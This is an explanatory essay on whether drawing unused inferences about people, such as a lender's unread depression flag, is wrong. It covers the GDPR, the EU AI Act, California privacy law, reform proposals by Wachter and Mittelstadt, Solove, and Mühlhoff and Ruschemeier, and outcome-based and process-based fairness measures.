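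The governments had planned to agree on a position in June, but a group led by Germany asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026) by the Czech industry association AAVIT. They agreed on 21 October, as the presidency announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council's position keeps the existing definition of personal data and allows some use of sensitive data for training AI models and for biometric verification, subject to safeguards. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to Tomas Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

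The main dispute has since moved from inferred traits to AI in general. In *AI* (2026), noyb attacks a provision that, on its reading, would let companies assume they have an overriding legitimate interest in processing personal data "in the context of AI". Legitimate interest is a ground under Article 6 and doesn't lift the ban in Article 9, so the provision would matter most for inferences about traits that Article 9 doesn't list, such as income or personality.

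Parliament has not yet settled its position, which Rudl expects it to do in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions can't begin until it does. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and the related ePrivacy rules, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026), so the final wording is hard to predict. As of December 2026, the omnibus has not changed the GDPR, and the Court's broad reading of Article 9 still applies.

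### Inferences that the AI Act bans

Consent can make an inference lawful under the GDPR, but it doesn't lift two bans on certain inferences in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. Both bans have applied since February 2025.

The first ban is on biometric categorisation, which means sorting people by their faces, voices or other bodily or behavioural characteristics. Nobody may sell or use an AI system that sorts individuals in this way to work out their sexual orientation or sex life, their race, their politics, their religious or philosophical beliefs, or whether they belong to a trade union. This rules out, for example, software that guesses from a photograph whether a man is gay. The ban applies to the use of the system, so a company that runs the software and ignores the answer has still broken the law. It doesn't cover categorising biometric data in law enforcement, or labelling or filtering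 lawfully acquired datasets, which can help developers check a system for bias.

The second ban covers AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education. An employer may not use software that judges from workers' faces whether they are sad or angry, even if it only stores the results. The ban exempts systems used for medical or safety reasons. The Act doesn't count pain or tiredness as emotions, so a system that detects drowsy pilots falls outside the ban. Using emotion recognition on customers is generally lawful, but the Act classes it as high-risk and requires the company to tell them.

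These bans are much narrower than Article 9. The ban on biometric categorisation doesn't cover health, and neither ban applies to the lender, which uses spending records and deals with applicants rather than employees. The reasons behind the bans are also different. According to the AI Act's recitals, the ban on emotion recognition exists partly because the technology works badly, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and partly because employers and schools have power over the people they would be monitoring. The first reason would lose much of its force if the software became reliable. The power imbalance would remain, but that concern is mostly about what employers and schools could do with the results.

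The ban on biometric categorisation is closer to the view that some inferences are objectionable in themselves. Apart from the exceptions, it applies regardless of how accurate the software is or who uses it. But legislators may have wanted a simple rule because they expected people to misuse such software, and a ban on the inference is easier to enforce than a ban on each misuse.

### California

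California's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws from other personal information to create a profile of someone. The profile can reflect the person's preferences, characteristics, psychological trends, behaviour, intelligence or abilities, among other things. European courts had to work out from cases whether inferences count as personal information.

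In a 2022 opinion, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, concluded that a person who asks a business what it knows about her is entitled to see the inferences it has generated internally, even if it drew them from public records that the California Consumer Privacy Act doesn't otherwise cover. The business doesn't have to reveal trade secrets, such as the algorithm it used. The right covers only inferences made to build a profile of her, so a shop that works out a customer's full postcode to deliver a parcel doesn't have to report it to her.

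The California Consumer Privacy Act rarely forbids a business to draw an inference. It gives people rights they must exercise themselves, such as the right to stop the sale of their information or to have mistakes corrected. People can also restrict what a business does with their sensitive information, but only if the business handles it in order to infer characteristics about them. The business's intention therefore matters under the Act, though not under Article 9 of the GDPR. The right to deletion covers only information the business collected from the person, which excludes inferences the business produced itself.

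A retailer that infers from a Californian customer's shopping that she is pregnant has usually done nothing unlawful, whether or not it uses the inference. It has to tell her about the inference if she asks, but she may have no reason to ask if it treats her the same as before. A loan applicant may not even have the right to be told, because the California Consumer Privacy Act exempts personal information covered by the federal law on financial privacy.

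## The proposed right to reasonable inferences, and proposals to regulate use instead

The GDPR covers the lender's flag, but Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute think this gives the applicant much less protection than it seems to. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), they call inferences "economy class" personal data. A person can usually see, correct or delete the data she supplied, but when she asks to do the same with an inference, the controller can more often invoke competing interests of its own, such as keeping a trade secret.

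Wachter and Mittelstadt trace the problem to the Court of Justice's view of what data-protection law is for. In *YS* and *Nowak*, the Court used that law to check the data that go into an assessment, and left complaints about the assessment itself to other bodies, such as those that hear exam appeals. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that this makes sense for exams and residence permits, because a disappointed applicant can complain elsewhere, but someone profiled by a company often can't. Unless another law applies, such as one against discrimination, the company can judge people by whatever standards it likes. Article 22 lets people contest some automated decisions, but Wachter and Mittelstadt expect this to help only if the company used wrong or incomplete data or broke some other rule. They would therefore not expect it to help a rejected loan applicant if the lender's data were accurate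 and complete and no rule governed how it judged applicants.

People have even less say over the model that produces a score. Wachter and Mittelstadt compare the model to the metric system. A patient's height is her personal data, but she gains no rights over the metric system when a doctor measures her in centimetres. A company can also build its model from other people's anonymous data, and the person it later scores has no rights over that data either.

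Part of this diagnosis is now out of date. In a shorter article, *Data protection in the age of Big Data*, Wachter complains that the Court applied the rules on sensitive data only where someone intended to infer a sensitive trait and had data reliable enough to do so. The Court's judgments since 2022 have dropped both conditions. But those judgments concern whether a company may process data about a person's health at all. They don't help an applicant who thinks that 0.4 is an unfair assessment of her, or that nobody should assess borrowers by how they shop.

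### What the right would require

The right to reasonable inferences would cover only high-risk inferences that a controller draws through big-data analytics. An inference counts as high-risk if it meets either of these conditions:

- It invades someone's privacy or damages her reputation, or is very likely to do so in the future.
- It is hard to verify, because it is a prediction or an opinion, and someone uses it to make an important decision.

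An important decision is one with legal or similarly significant effects. That wording comes from Article 22, but here it also covers decisions that humans make. Wachter and Mittelstadt are not quite consistent about whether an inference must meet both conditions. In one passage they join the conditions with "and", which would require both. In a later passage they say either is enough, because requiring both would probably set too high a threshold, but they leave this open to debate.

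Before drawing high-risk inferences at scale, the controller would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference and why the inference is acceptable and relevant for the intended purpose or decision. It would also have to show that its data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. At a minimum, people would be told what the controller means to infer or why, how far it relies on proxies for sensitive traits, and whether it uses any counterintuitive links, such as judging creditworthiness by how someone clicks. The same duties would apply to a company that gets its inferences from someone else.

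Afterwards, a person could challenge an inference that she considers inaccurate or unreasonable. If the inference is verifiable, such as "Jessie is a homeowner", she can send proof, and the controller will presumably correct it. Nobody can yet prove or disprove that Jade will default on a loan in the next five years, so Jade can only offer more information and try to change the controller's mind. The controller has to engage with her objection but can keep its assessment.

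### Whether the right reaches the unread flag

If the lender refused loans to flagged applicants, the right would clearly apply, since the flag is a prediction and refusing a loan is an important decision. The unread flag affects no decision, so it counts as high-risk only if it invades privacy or damages reputation. It hasn't damaged anyone's reputation, because nobody has read it. It could if the database leaked, but the definition requires future damage to be highly likely, and a careful lender could argue that a leak is unlikely.

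The remaining ground is privacy, and Wachter and Mittelstadt don't define when an inference invades it. The right can't settle the philosophical dispute, because its scope depends on the answer. The flag can violate the applicants' privacy under Munch's account of inquiry even though nobody reads it, but it doesn't under Mainz's Inference Principle if the lender obtained the records legitimately.

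"A Right to Reasonable Inferences" describes the right as a "right on how to be seen", which doesn't fit an unread flag well, since no one sees the applicant through it. But it also calls for controllers to justify any intention to infer sensitive attributes from data that aren't sensitive, without stating that a decision must follow. On balance, the right probably covers the flag. If both conditions had to be met, it would cover no unused inferences.

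A lender would find it very hard to justify an unread flag. Wachter and Mittelstadt treat the condition about privacy and reputation as a test of proportionality, in which the benefit of an inference has to be worth the damage. A flag that nobody uses has no benefit, so even slight damage would be too much. The lender also couldn't say what the flag is relevant to. A second lender that used the same flag to offer struggling borrowers a payment break would have a much better case, although its inference has a bigger effect on people's lives, because it has a reason for looking into its customers' health.

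The lender would have less trouble with reliability. It could report that 40% of flagged applicants have depression and that the software misses 40 of the 100 applicants who have it. But to get those figures, somebody first had to run the software on people whose health they knew. Wachter and Mittelstadt included the words "at scale" so that controllers can explore data and test methods like this before they have to justify anything. The right therefore deliberately excludes some unused inferences. A lender that ran the software once on 1,000 applicants as a trial, then forgot about the results, might not have to justify them.

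The duty to notify people also has a drawback. On Calo's account of harm, telling 1,000 applicants that the lender searches their spending for signs of depression could cause the first harm, because it would make them feel watched. But applicants who know about the search can go to another lender, and a lender that has no use for the flag may well drop the software rather than announce it.

### Accurate but unwelcome inferences

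Wachter and Mittelstadt use "reasonable" to mean more than "well supported by the evidence". If it meant only that, the applicant would have no complaint left once the software improved to the point where 95% of the people it flagged had depression and it missed almost nobody. Wachter and Mittelstadt doubt that Facebook profiles and networks of friends are relevant to a loan, however well they predict repayment. They also warn that inferring a gambling or alcohol addiction in order to target advertising may harm the person, and such an inference would presumably do more harm if it were right.

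An inference can therefore be unreasonable in their sense even if the evidence for it is excellent. This avoids the main objection to the idea that beliefs can wrong people, which is that nobody should have to hold a credence lower than the evidence supports. Under the proposed right, a lender whose evidence supports a credence of 0.95 would not have to lower it to 0.4, but would have to explain why it is working out the number at all.

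It is much less clear what would count as a good answer. Wachter and Mittelstadt reject people's expectations as the standard, because a practice can become normal without being justified. They also don't want controllers to assess proportionality on their own. They hope that companies, individuals and society will work out the standards together, sector by sector. In her shorter article, Wachter likewise calls for further research on what society finds reasonable. Until someone sets those standards, companies would have to give reasons, but there would be little basis for rejecting them. Wachter and Mittelstadt find a similar fault with the existing right to contest automated decisions.

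The right to challenge an inference works best for people the controller has misjudged. Wachter and Mittelstadt say that accurate assessment is in the interests of both sides. It would help the 90 healthy applicants whom the original software flags, though they would have to discuss their health with a lender to get the flag removed. But it is against the interests of the 60 who have depression and would rather the lender didn't know. They could object that spending records are an intrusive source, or that depression is irrelevant to an approval rule that doesn't use it, but the lender could listen and still keep the flag.

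Article 9 of the GDPR already protects the traits it lists better than the proposed right to reasonable inferences would, since a good explanation doesn't lift its ban on processing health data. The proposed right would make more difference for traits that Article 9 doesn't list, such as being impulsive, lonely or short of money.

### Trade secrets, free expression and the burden on companies

Companies could resist the right by claiming that their inferences are trade secrets. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive protects information that is not generally known, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Wachter and Mittelstadt think that inferred data will fall under this definition, so a lender might call even the flag a trade secret. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions,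 had recommended an article guaranteeing people's access to their data, but legislators moved the point to a recital.

Wachter and Mittelstadt answer that the law has to balance the two interests. They would have companies explain their choice of data and models to regulators or to the people concerned. They reject the simplest solution, letting people stop companies from building models or control how companies use them, because the public also benefits from models. Their proposal seems fair in the lender's case, since the lender can say that it infers depression from spending without revealing which purchases count. California's attorney general made a similar distinction when he required businesses to disclose inferences but not algorithms.

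Wachter and Mittelstadt also accept that the right would have to be weighed against freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. People constantly draw conclusions about each other. A journalist works out which minister leaked a document, and a butcher remembers what a regular customer likes. A law that banned people from drawing or sharing such conclusions would restrict much ordinary speech. Wachter and Mittelstadt can reply that they are proposing a duty to explain, that it applies only to high-risk inferences from big-data analytics, and that companies would keep the final say over how they assess people. The objection also has little force for an unread flag, because nobody learns anything from it.

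Research is harder to separate from intrusion. Ohm (2021), in *How to Regulate Harmful Inferences*, reviews work by the legal scholar Alicia Solow-Niederman, who accepts that inference can serve science as well as cause harm, and calls it challenging to prevent the harm while permitting the science. The exemption for small-scale analysis helps, but it wouldn't cover a study of a whole country's medical records. Wachter and Mittelstadt don't say how many people an analysis must cover before it counts as "at scale".

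The proposal's best evidence that companies could bear the burden is a German law on credit scoring that took effect in 2010. It required scientifically sound methods and relevant, lawfully obtained data. Companies could not base a prediction on a person's address alone and had to tell her if they used it at all. The law is no longer in force, and it was narrower than the proposed right because it concerned credit scoring and didn't give people a general right to challenge what companies inferred about them.

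The GDPR still contains no right to reasonable inferences. California lets people see certain inferences but doesn't make businesses justify them beforehand, while the EU's AI Act instead bans a few kinds of inference outright. In *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law*, Cofone (2026) notes that the law often doesn't protect inferences and calls for ways to review and challenge them.

### Solove's proposal to regulate harm and risk

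Daniel Solove, an American law professor, thinks inferences undermine privacy law too deeply for a new right to fix. In his October essay *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (Solove, 2026), he argues that inferences defeat both of the law's main methods.

One method is to tell people what data a company collects and let them decide whether to agree. Target's customers knew they were buying unscented lotion, soap, cotton balls and vitamins, but they didn't know these purchases could reveal a pregnancy, so they couldn't meaningfully agree to that inference. The company may not know in advance what it will infer either, since AI finds patterns that people don't see. Solove calls the idea that customers control their data in these circumstances a farce.

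Solove overstates when he says that the GDPR requires people to opt in, since consent is only one of its legal grounds for processing personal data. But the GDPR does require companies to tell people how they process their data, and a company can't describe an inference it hasn't thought of yet.

The other method is to give extra protection to sensitive data. Solove cites an overview of 327 studies in which researchers inferred traits including health, religion, politics, income and sexual orientation. From people's Facebook likes, researchers could infer race with 95% accuracy and political party with 85%, but drug use with only 65%, which is not impressive given that a coin toss is right half the time when two answers are equally common. Some traits are therefore hard to infer from some data, but the results vary so much that lawmakers can't list in advance which data are harmless.

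Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, had already argued that special categories are unworkable. If the law counts data as sensitive whenever someone could infer a sensitive trait from them, nearly all personal data are sensitive and most organisations are breaking the law. If it counts only data that state the trait openly, companies can avoid the rule by using proxies. The Court of Justice has come close to the broad rule, and the leaked draft of the Digital Omnibus would have moved towards the narrow one. Solove concludes that lawmakers can't tell from the data alone how much protection they need, so the rules should depend on the harm and risk of collecting, using or transferring them. A shopping list that is harmless at the till could be dangerous if an abusive partner got hold of it.

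Solove's proposal in *Data Is What Data Does* covers risk, so it could regulate a flag that does nothing, even though the title, taken literally, implies otherwise. By storing 1,000 scores for depression, the lender creates a risk of leaks and later misuse, and a risk-based law might require it to secure the scores well or delete them. Legislators could pass such a law without deciding whether a risk is itself a harm, which Calo denies, just as they already forbid drunk driving even when the driver hits no one.

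But this would do little for an applicant who thinks the lender was wrong to look into her health at all. Her complaint isn't about security, and her legal position would weaken as the lender protected the flag better. A risk-based law is also harder to follow. The lender can easily tell that depression is a health condition, but to know its duties under Solove's approach, it would have to estimate who might misuse the flag and how badly.

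Like Solove, Wachter and Mittelstadt find the line between sensitive and other data unhelpful, and they want protection to depend mainly on how people use data and with what effect. They differ from him mostly in asking people who use data to give reasons beforehand.

Cofone, writing about data brokers, takes a position between theirs. Like Solove, Cofone holds that personal information does no harm just by being in a database. Cofone sees the danger in what a company can infer from it. If a woman hiding from a stalker gets a broker to delete her address, the broker could still infer roughly where she lives from her relatives' records and her phone's location. Even a list of five addresses, four of them wrong, would help the stalker. Deleting one person's records doesn't remove the patterns that make such inferences possible, because those patterns come from many other people's data. Cofone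 therefore wants the law to limit companies' capacity to infer as well as what they do with particular inferences.

### Purpose limits on predictive models

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier would limit that capacity by controlling the models. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2024), they imagine researchers at a public university hospital who want to improve psychiatric diagnosis. Patients volunteer voice recordings and anonymized medical records, and the researchers train a model that can detect depression from speech. They then sell the model to an insurance company, which runs it on recordings of people who phone its hotline.

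The GDPR's principle of purpose limitation requires a controller to collect personal data for a stated purpose and not process them in ways incompatible with it. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier think the insurer can easily avoid this principle. The researchers made the data anonymous, and if they trained the model with suitable methods, it contains no personal data, so the principle no longer applies when they sell the model. The GDPR applies again once the insurer analyses a caller's voice, but the insurer can make her consent a condition of getting cover.

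The insurer might also build the hospital's model into a larger one that calculates premiums. The larger model could use the caller's probable depression without storing or displaying it. That is the reverse of the lender's case, because the inference changes a decision but leaves no record. A law that covered only recorded inferences would not apply to it.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose two rules. The first would let people train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. The second would require anyone who trains a model on a dataset to prove why the data was originally collected and keep to that purpose. This would stop an insurer from getting round the first rule by buying anonymized recordings and training its own model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite UK Biobank, a large medical database, which they say shared anonymized data with insurance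 companies.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier give three reasons for these rules. Volunteers who wanted to help patients would feel betrayed if their recordings helped an insurer turn people down, and might stop volunteering. The people the insurer assesses lose privacy, even though they were never in the study. And whoever has the model has power over anyone whose voice they can record, even before they use the model. They think this power is itself a reason for regulation, and that a model is riskier the less public control there is over its uses. They would make developers register with a supervisory authority if their models could be put to high-risk uses.

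Owning a model doesn't wrong anyone in particular, just as a locksmith who could open every door in town hasn't broken into any of them. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier don't need to show otherwise, because they defend their rules as a way of preventing harm. It is easier to control a few models than to check every use of them. People who have been assessed unfairly often can't prove it, and few go to court.

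The rules also have weaknesses. Wachter and Mittelstadt observe that companies tend to state very vague purposes. A hospital could give its purpose as "improving health and wellbeing" and sell its model to almost anyone. A strict authority could prevent this, but it might also block good uses. A crisis helpline that wanted to use the model to identify callers at risk would have to argue that this counts as medical care. The rules also limit only the reuse of data and models, so a lender that openly recruited volunteers to help it detect depression in borrowers could train a model on the volunteers' data and use it for that purpose, subject to the GDPR.

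### What each proposal would do about an unused inference

The proposals apply at different moments. In the table's example, the lender bought its software from medical researchers whose volunteers gave their data to improve treatment.

| What the lender does | Wachter and Mittelstadt | Solove | Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the software but never runs it | No duty, as it has drawn no inference | Little or no duty | Forbidden |
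| Runs it and ignores the flags | Must justify the flags if they invade privacy | Must limit the risk of leaks and later use | Forbidden |
| Refuses loans to flagged applicants | Must justify the flags | Stricter rules, in proportion to the harm | Forbidden |

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal would do the most to prevent the unused inference, but for reasons that have little to do with the inference itself. The lender would break the rule even if it never ran the software, and would comply if the volunteers had given their data for screening borrowers. Only Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal could treat the inference itself as the problem, and only if inferring a trait can invade privacy.

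The proposals also differ in whether anyone would find out about the inference. Applicants don't complain about a flag they don't know about, so under a law that depended on harm alone, an authority would have little reason to inspect the lender until the flags leaked or someone used them. Wachter and Mittelstadt would make the lender announce what it was going to infer before it began. Under Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rules, an authority could start from the register of models and ask the researchers to name the buyers of their model.

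## Fairness views that judge only outcomes

Much of the research on algorithmic fairness is based on the outcome-only view, under which there is nothing wrong with the lender's unread flag. On this view, a lender's fairness depends on which applicants get loans and how often the lender misjudges them. Anything else the lender infers about them matters only if it affects those results.

Some researchers who take this view want a particular statistic to be equal across groups. Others think equal statistics are a poor guide and prefer to weigh the costs and benefits of decisions directly. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that a lender should usually estimate each applicant's risk as accurately as it can and lend to everyone below a chosen risk level.

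### Three measures of fairness

Let A be 1 for an applicant with depression and 0 for anyone else. Let D be 1 if the lender approves her loan, and let Y be 1 if she would repay it. R is the lender's estimate of the chance that she would repay. The expression P(D = 1 | A = 1) then means the share of applicants with depression whom the lender approves. Researchers most often discuss three measures:

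- Demographic parity: the lender approves the same share of each group. P(D = 1 | A = 1) = P(D = 1 | A = 0).
- Equalised odds: among people who would repay, the lender approves the same share of each group, and likewise among people who would default. P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = 0), for y = 0 and y = 1.
- Calibration: people with the same estimate repay equally often in each group. P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 0), for every r.

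Suppose the lender uses income and repayment history to give each of its 1,000 applicants an estimate of either 0.9 or 0.4, and approves everyone with 0.9. Suppose we also know who would repay if given a loan, which real lenders can't observe for people they turn down.

| | Depression | No depression |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 63 | 567 |
| Approved, would default | 7 | 63 |
| Rejected, would repay | 12 | 108 |
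| Rejected, would default | 18 | 162 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

The lender approves 70 of the 100 applicants with depression and 630 of the other 900, which is 70% of each group, so demographic parity holds. Equalised odds holds too, because in each group the lender approves 84% of those who would repay and 28% of those who would default. The estimates are also calibrated, because in both groups 90% of the people with an estimate of 0.9 would repay, and 40% of those with an estimate of 0.4 would.

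The lender can satisfy all three because applicants with depression are as likely to repay as anyone else. If the groups repaid at different rates, the lender could not satisfy both equalised odds and calibration, except in special cases such as perfect prediction. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) describes how this conflict led to a dispute about COMPAS, software for scoring defendants. The news organisation ProPublica accused the software's developer of racial discrimination because the scores violated equalised odds, and the developer replied that they were calibrated.

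Calibration is also a weak guarantee by itself. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to minorities, so it estimates risk from neighbourhood alone and ignores income and credit history. It can then turn down creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk neighbourhoods. If everyone in a given neighbourhood defaults at a similar rate regardless of race, the estimates are still calibrated.

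### Why an unused inference changes none of them

The three measures have something in common that settles how they treat the unread flag. The proof is short:

1. Before the software runs, each applicant has four values: A, D, R and Y.
2. Each measure compares shares of applicants, and anyone can work out those shares by counting how many applicants have each combination of the four values.
3. Running the software gives each applicant a fifth value, the flag. Because the lender ignores it, the first four values stay as they were.
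4. Every count is therefore the same as before, and so is every measure.

The accuracy and sensitivity of the extra inference make no difference. The lender could infer every applicant's religion and sexual orientation, and all three measures would stay the same as long as it ignored those inferences. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), call a measure "oblivious" if it depends only on the actual outcome, the group, and the prediction or score. The proof applies to every oblivious measure, including any proposed in the future.

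The measures change once the lender uses the flag. Suppose the 700 approved applicants include 42 of the 60 flagged applicants who have depression and 63 of the 90 who don't, and the lender now rejects all 105.

| | Approved, depression | Approved, no depression | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software never run | 70 of 100 (70%) | 630 of 900 (70%) | 0 points |
| Software run, flags ignored | 70 of 100 (70%) | 630 of 900 (70%) | 0 points |
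| Software run, flagged applicants rejected | 28 of 100 (28%) | 567 of 900 (63%) | 35 points |

The proof assumes that the software doesn't affect whether people repay. If an applicant found out about the flag and was so upset that she missed payments, Y would change and some of the measures might too.

A similar argument covers a well-known definition of fairness that doesn't compare groups at all. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require a system to treat similar people similarly. They assume that someone, perhaps a regulator, has defined a distance d(x, y) between any two people x and y, which is small if the two are alike in ways that matter for the decision. The system assigns each person a probability for each possible outcome, written M(x). It is fair if, for every pair of people,

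D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. For a loan that the lender either approves or refuses, D can simply be the difference between the two people's chances of approval. Two applicants at a distance of 0.1 may then have chances that differ by at most 10 percentage points. The ignored flag changes nobody's chances, so if the lender met this condition before running the software, it still meets it afterwards.

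Fairness measures that look only at outcomes don't detect an inference that never changes a decision, but that doesn't show the inference is harmless. People who think inferring a trait can wrong someone may conclude that these measures leave out something that matters. To defend the outcome-only view, its supporters need to explain why they would leave it out.

### Proxies and unequal results

Fairness views that judge only outcomes have a good reason to do so, because attempts to make systems fair by keeping traits out of them have usually failed. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes fairness through unawareness, under which a system counts as fair if its designers leave sensitive attributes out of the data and never use them explicitly. This usually doesn't work, because other data carry the same information. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025)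 gives two examples. A name on a résumé can reveal gender by itself, and a browsing history can reveal it through a combination of visits.

Dwork and colleagues use the term "redundant encodings" for other data that reveal a sensitive attribute. They think deleting the fields for sex and "interested in men/women" from a Facebook profile would almost certainly not hide that someone is gay. They cite an informal study, known as "Gaydar", that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends. A system can discriminate through such encodings even if nobody has noticed them.

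A competitor of our lender has never inferred anyone's health and has no record of who has depression. Its approval rule, which it trained on past loans, happens to reject everyone who shows the spending pattern that our lender's software looks for. If the two lenders had the same applicants and otherwise the same rule, the competitor would approve 28% of those with depression and 63% of the rest. Our lender keeps a list of people who may be depressed but approves 70% of both groups. A person with depression who needed a loan would do better to apply to our lender, yet regulators who looked only for inferences would wrongly pursue our lender instead of the competitor.

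Corbett-Davies and Goel think that a rule against using a trait can also hurt the people it was meant to protect. In many places, women reoffend less often than men with the same criminal history, so software that ignores sex overstates women's risk. In Broward County, Florida, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time, and men with that score more than 60% of the time. A judge who relied on the score would detain some women while releasing more dangerous men. Wisconsin uses separate risk assessments for women and men to avoid this.

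In an expanded version of that article, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) use the same argument against most formal definitions of fairness, including several that compare results. They show that a college required to satisfy some popular definitions could end up with a student body both less diverse and less well prepared than one it could otherwise have admitted. They would rather the college decide how much diversity and preparation matter and then choose the admissions policy that best achieves both. An inference that nobody uses would not count in that calculation, unless it had drawbacks of its own.

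This is a strong argument about priorities. If regulators can investigate only one of the two lenders, they should choose the competitor. But someone who objects to the unread flag can agree that the competitor is worse and still think our lender should not have run the software. The argument shows that preventing inferences is not enough to make results fair, but inferring could still be wrong for some other reason.

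### Rules about how decisions are made

Corbett-Davies and colleagues sort formal definitions of fairness into two groups. One limits the disparities that decisions produce, and the other limits how protected traits such as race and sex affect decisions. The second group is about process, so it might seem more likely to condemn an inference that is never used.

Its simplest member is anti-classification, which forbids decisions that take protected traits into account. Corbett-Davies and Goel state it formally by splitting what the lender knows about an applicant, x, into protected traits and everything else, which they write x_u. If d is the decision rule, anti-classification requires that

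d(x) = d(x′) whenever x_u = x′_u

Under one fairness view that judges only outcomes, two applicants who differ only in a protected trait must get the same decision. Suppose depression is a protected trait and a lender has software that infers it. The lender's rule uses only income and repayment history, so it complies whether or not the software has run.

The lender would also comply if it rejected everyone with a flag. The software works out the flag from spending, which is not a protected trait. Two applicants with the same spending would have the same flag and get the same decision. A rule that forbids lenders to use a trait they have on record therefore permits them to infer the trait and use the inference instead. Some researchers avoid this by extending the rule to proxies, but proxies are hard to define because nearly everything a lender might use correlates a little with some protected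 trait. The law tends to treat a piece of information as a proxy if the decision-maker means it to stand in for the trait. A flag that the lender created to detect depression would clearly meet that test.

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test that doesn't depend on intent. Sharma works for the American lender Upstart and writes about disparate treatment, which in US law means using a protected trait or a proxy for it to make decisions. (Disparate impact, by contrast, means that a neutral rule produces unequal results.) The test looks for any range of a variable's values in which members of the protected group are unusually common. To allow for groups of different sizes, it uses the Bayes factor, B, which says how many times as common those values are among members of the group as among other people. If the group makes up a share π of all applicants, the variable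 counts as a proxy when the group's share within some range reaches

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

In the lender's case, π is 0.1. The flag is six times as common among applicants with depression as among those without it, so setting B to 6 in the formula gives 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4, the share of flagged applicants who have depression. The flag would count as a proxy if the lender chose a B of 5, which gives a threshold of about 0.36, but not if it chose a B of 10, which gives about 0.53. Sharma leaves the choice of B to the lender and suggests looking at variables that people already accept and that also differ between groups, such as credit scores.

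Even with a strict threshold, a lender testing for proxies would check only the variables its decision rule uses, so it would not check an inferred trait that the rule ignores. Anti-classification and bans on proxies both forbid using a trait, but not inferring it.

Several researchers have recently argued that a process can be unfair even if its results are fair. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that a model can approve two groups at the same rate while relying on different proxies for each. In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) imagine two loan applicants from different groups with nearly identical finances. A model approves one because of her credit score and income, and the other mainly because of her employment history and collateral. Popoola and Sheppard call this hidden procedural bias and consider it illegal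 under American lending law, even though both applicants get their loans.

Popoola and Sheppard detect hidden bias by matching each person in the data with someone from the other group who has similar finances and the same record of repaying or defaulting. They then estimate how much each piece of information contributed to the model's prediction for each of the two people, using the same baseline for both. If the contributions differ by more than the people's finances would explain, the model is probably applying different standards to the two groups. They found substantial hidden bias in models that satisfied measures of equal outcomes on several datasets, including American mortgage data.

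Their idea applies to the loan officer who counts the flag against an applicant but approves her anyway. The flag changes his reasoning but not his decision, so someone who judges only outcomes can't criticise him without also considering what he would do in other cases. The idea doesn't apply to a flag that nobody reads. A model's prediction can't depend on information it never receives, so the test gives a contribution of zero for everyone, whether or not the flag exists.

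### Predictive justice, demeaning treatment and respect

Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* that a prediction can be unjust apart from its effects. They hold that a model can be morally criticised for performing differently for systematically disadvantaged groups, however its predictions are used. They relate this to doxastic wrongs, in which a belief itself wrongs someone.

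Suppose that 300 of the 900 applicants without depression belong to a disadvantaged ethnic minority. The software wrongly flags 60 of those 300, or 20%, but only 30 of the other 600, or 5%. The measures of who gets loans still don't change when the lender ignores the flags. But the difference shows up if we treat the flag itself as the prediction and compare its error rates between the two groups. Lazar and Stone's theory would give us reason to criticise the software for that difference, even though nobody was denied a loan because of a flag.

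Fairness theory comes closest to condemning an unused inference when it objects that the inference is wrong more often for some people than for others. If the developers improved the software until it made equally few mistakes about everyone, that objection would disappear. But the lender would then know about more of its applicants' illnesses, which would not satisfy applicants who wanted to keep their depression private.

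The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman would probably not count even the unequal errors as unfair in themselves. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she argues that equal predictive accuracy makes a score mean the same thing for each group, which is relevant to what we should believe about someone. Fairness usually concerns how we act, so she thinks accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. She considers the ratio of false positives to false negatives more useful. A difference between groups in that ratio is a reason to suspect unfairness, though it doesn't make a system unfair.

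Hellman, however, does not judge only outcomes. She holds that drawing distinctions among people is wrong when it demeans them. To demean someone is to have power over her and express that she is less worthy of concern and respect. Whether an act expresses this depends on context and convention. A lender, for example, has power over people who need loans. If it announced that it would screen only one ethnic group for mental illness, the screening might demean that group's members even if the lender approved every loan.

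On Hellman's account, drawing an inference can be wrong even if it is never used, provided that drawing it sends a demeaning message. It is much less clear what message the unread flag sends, since the lender screened everyone and told no one. A defender could reply that a list of depressed people is degrading even in a locked drawer, but hospitals keep such lists too, and few people think those lists demean the patients. The defender would have to object to something specific about this lender's list, such as the lender having no good reason to keep it.

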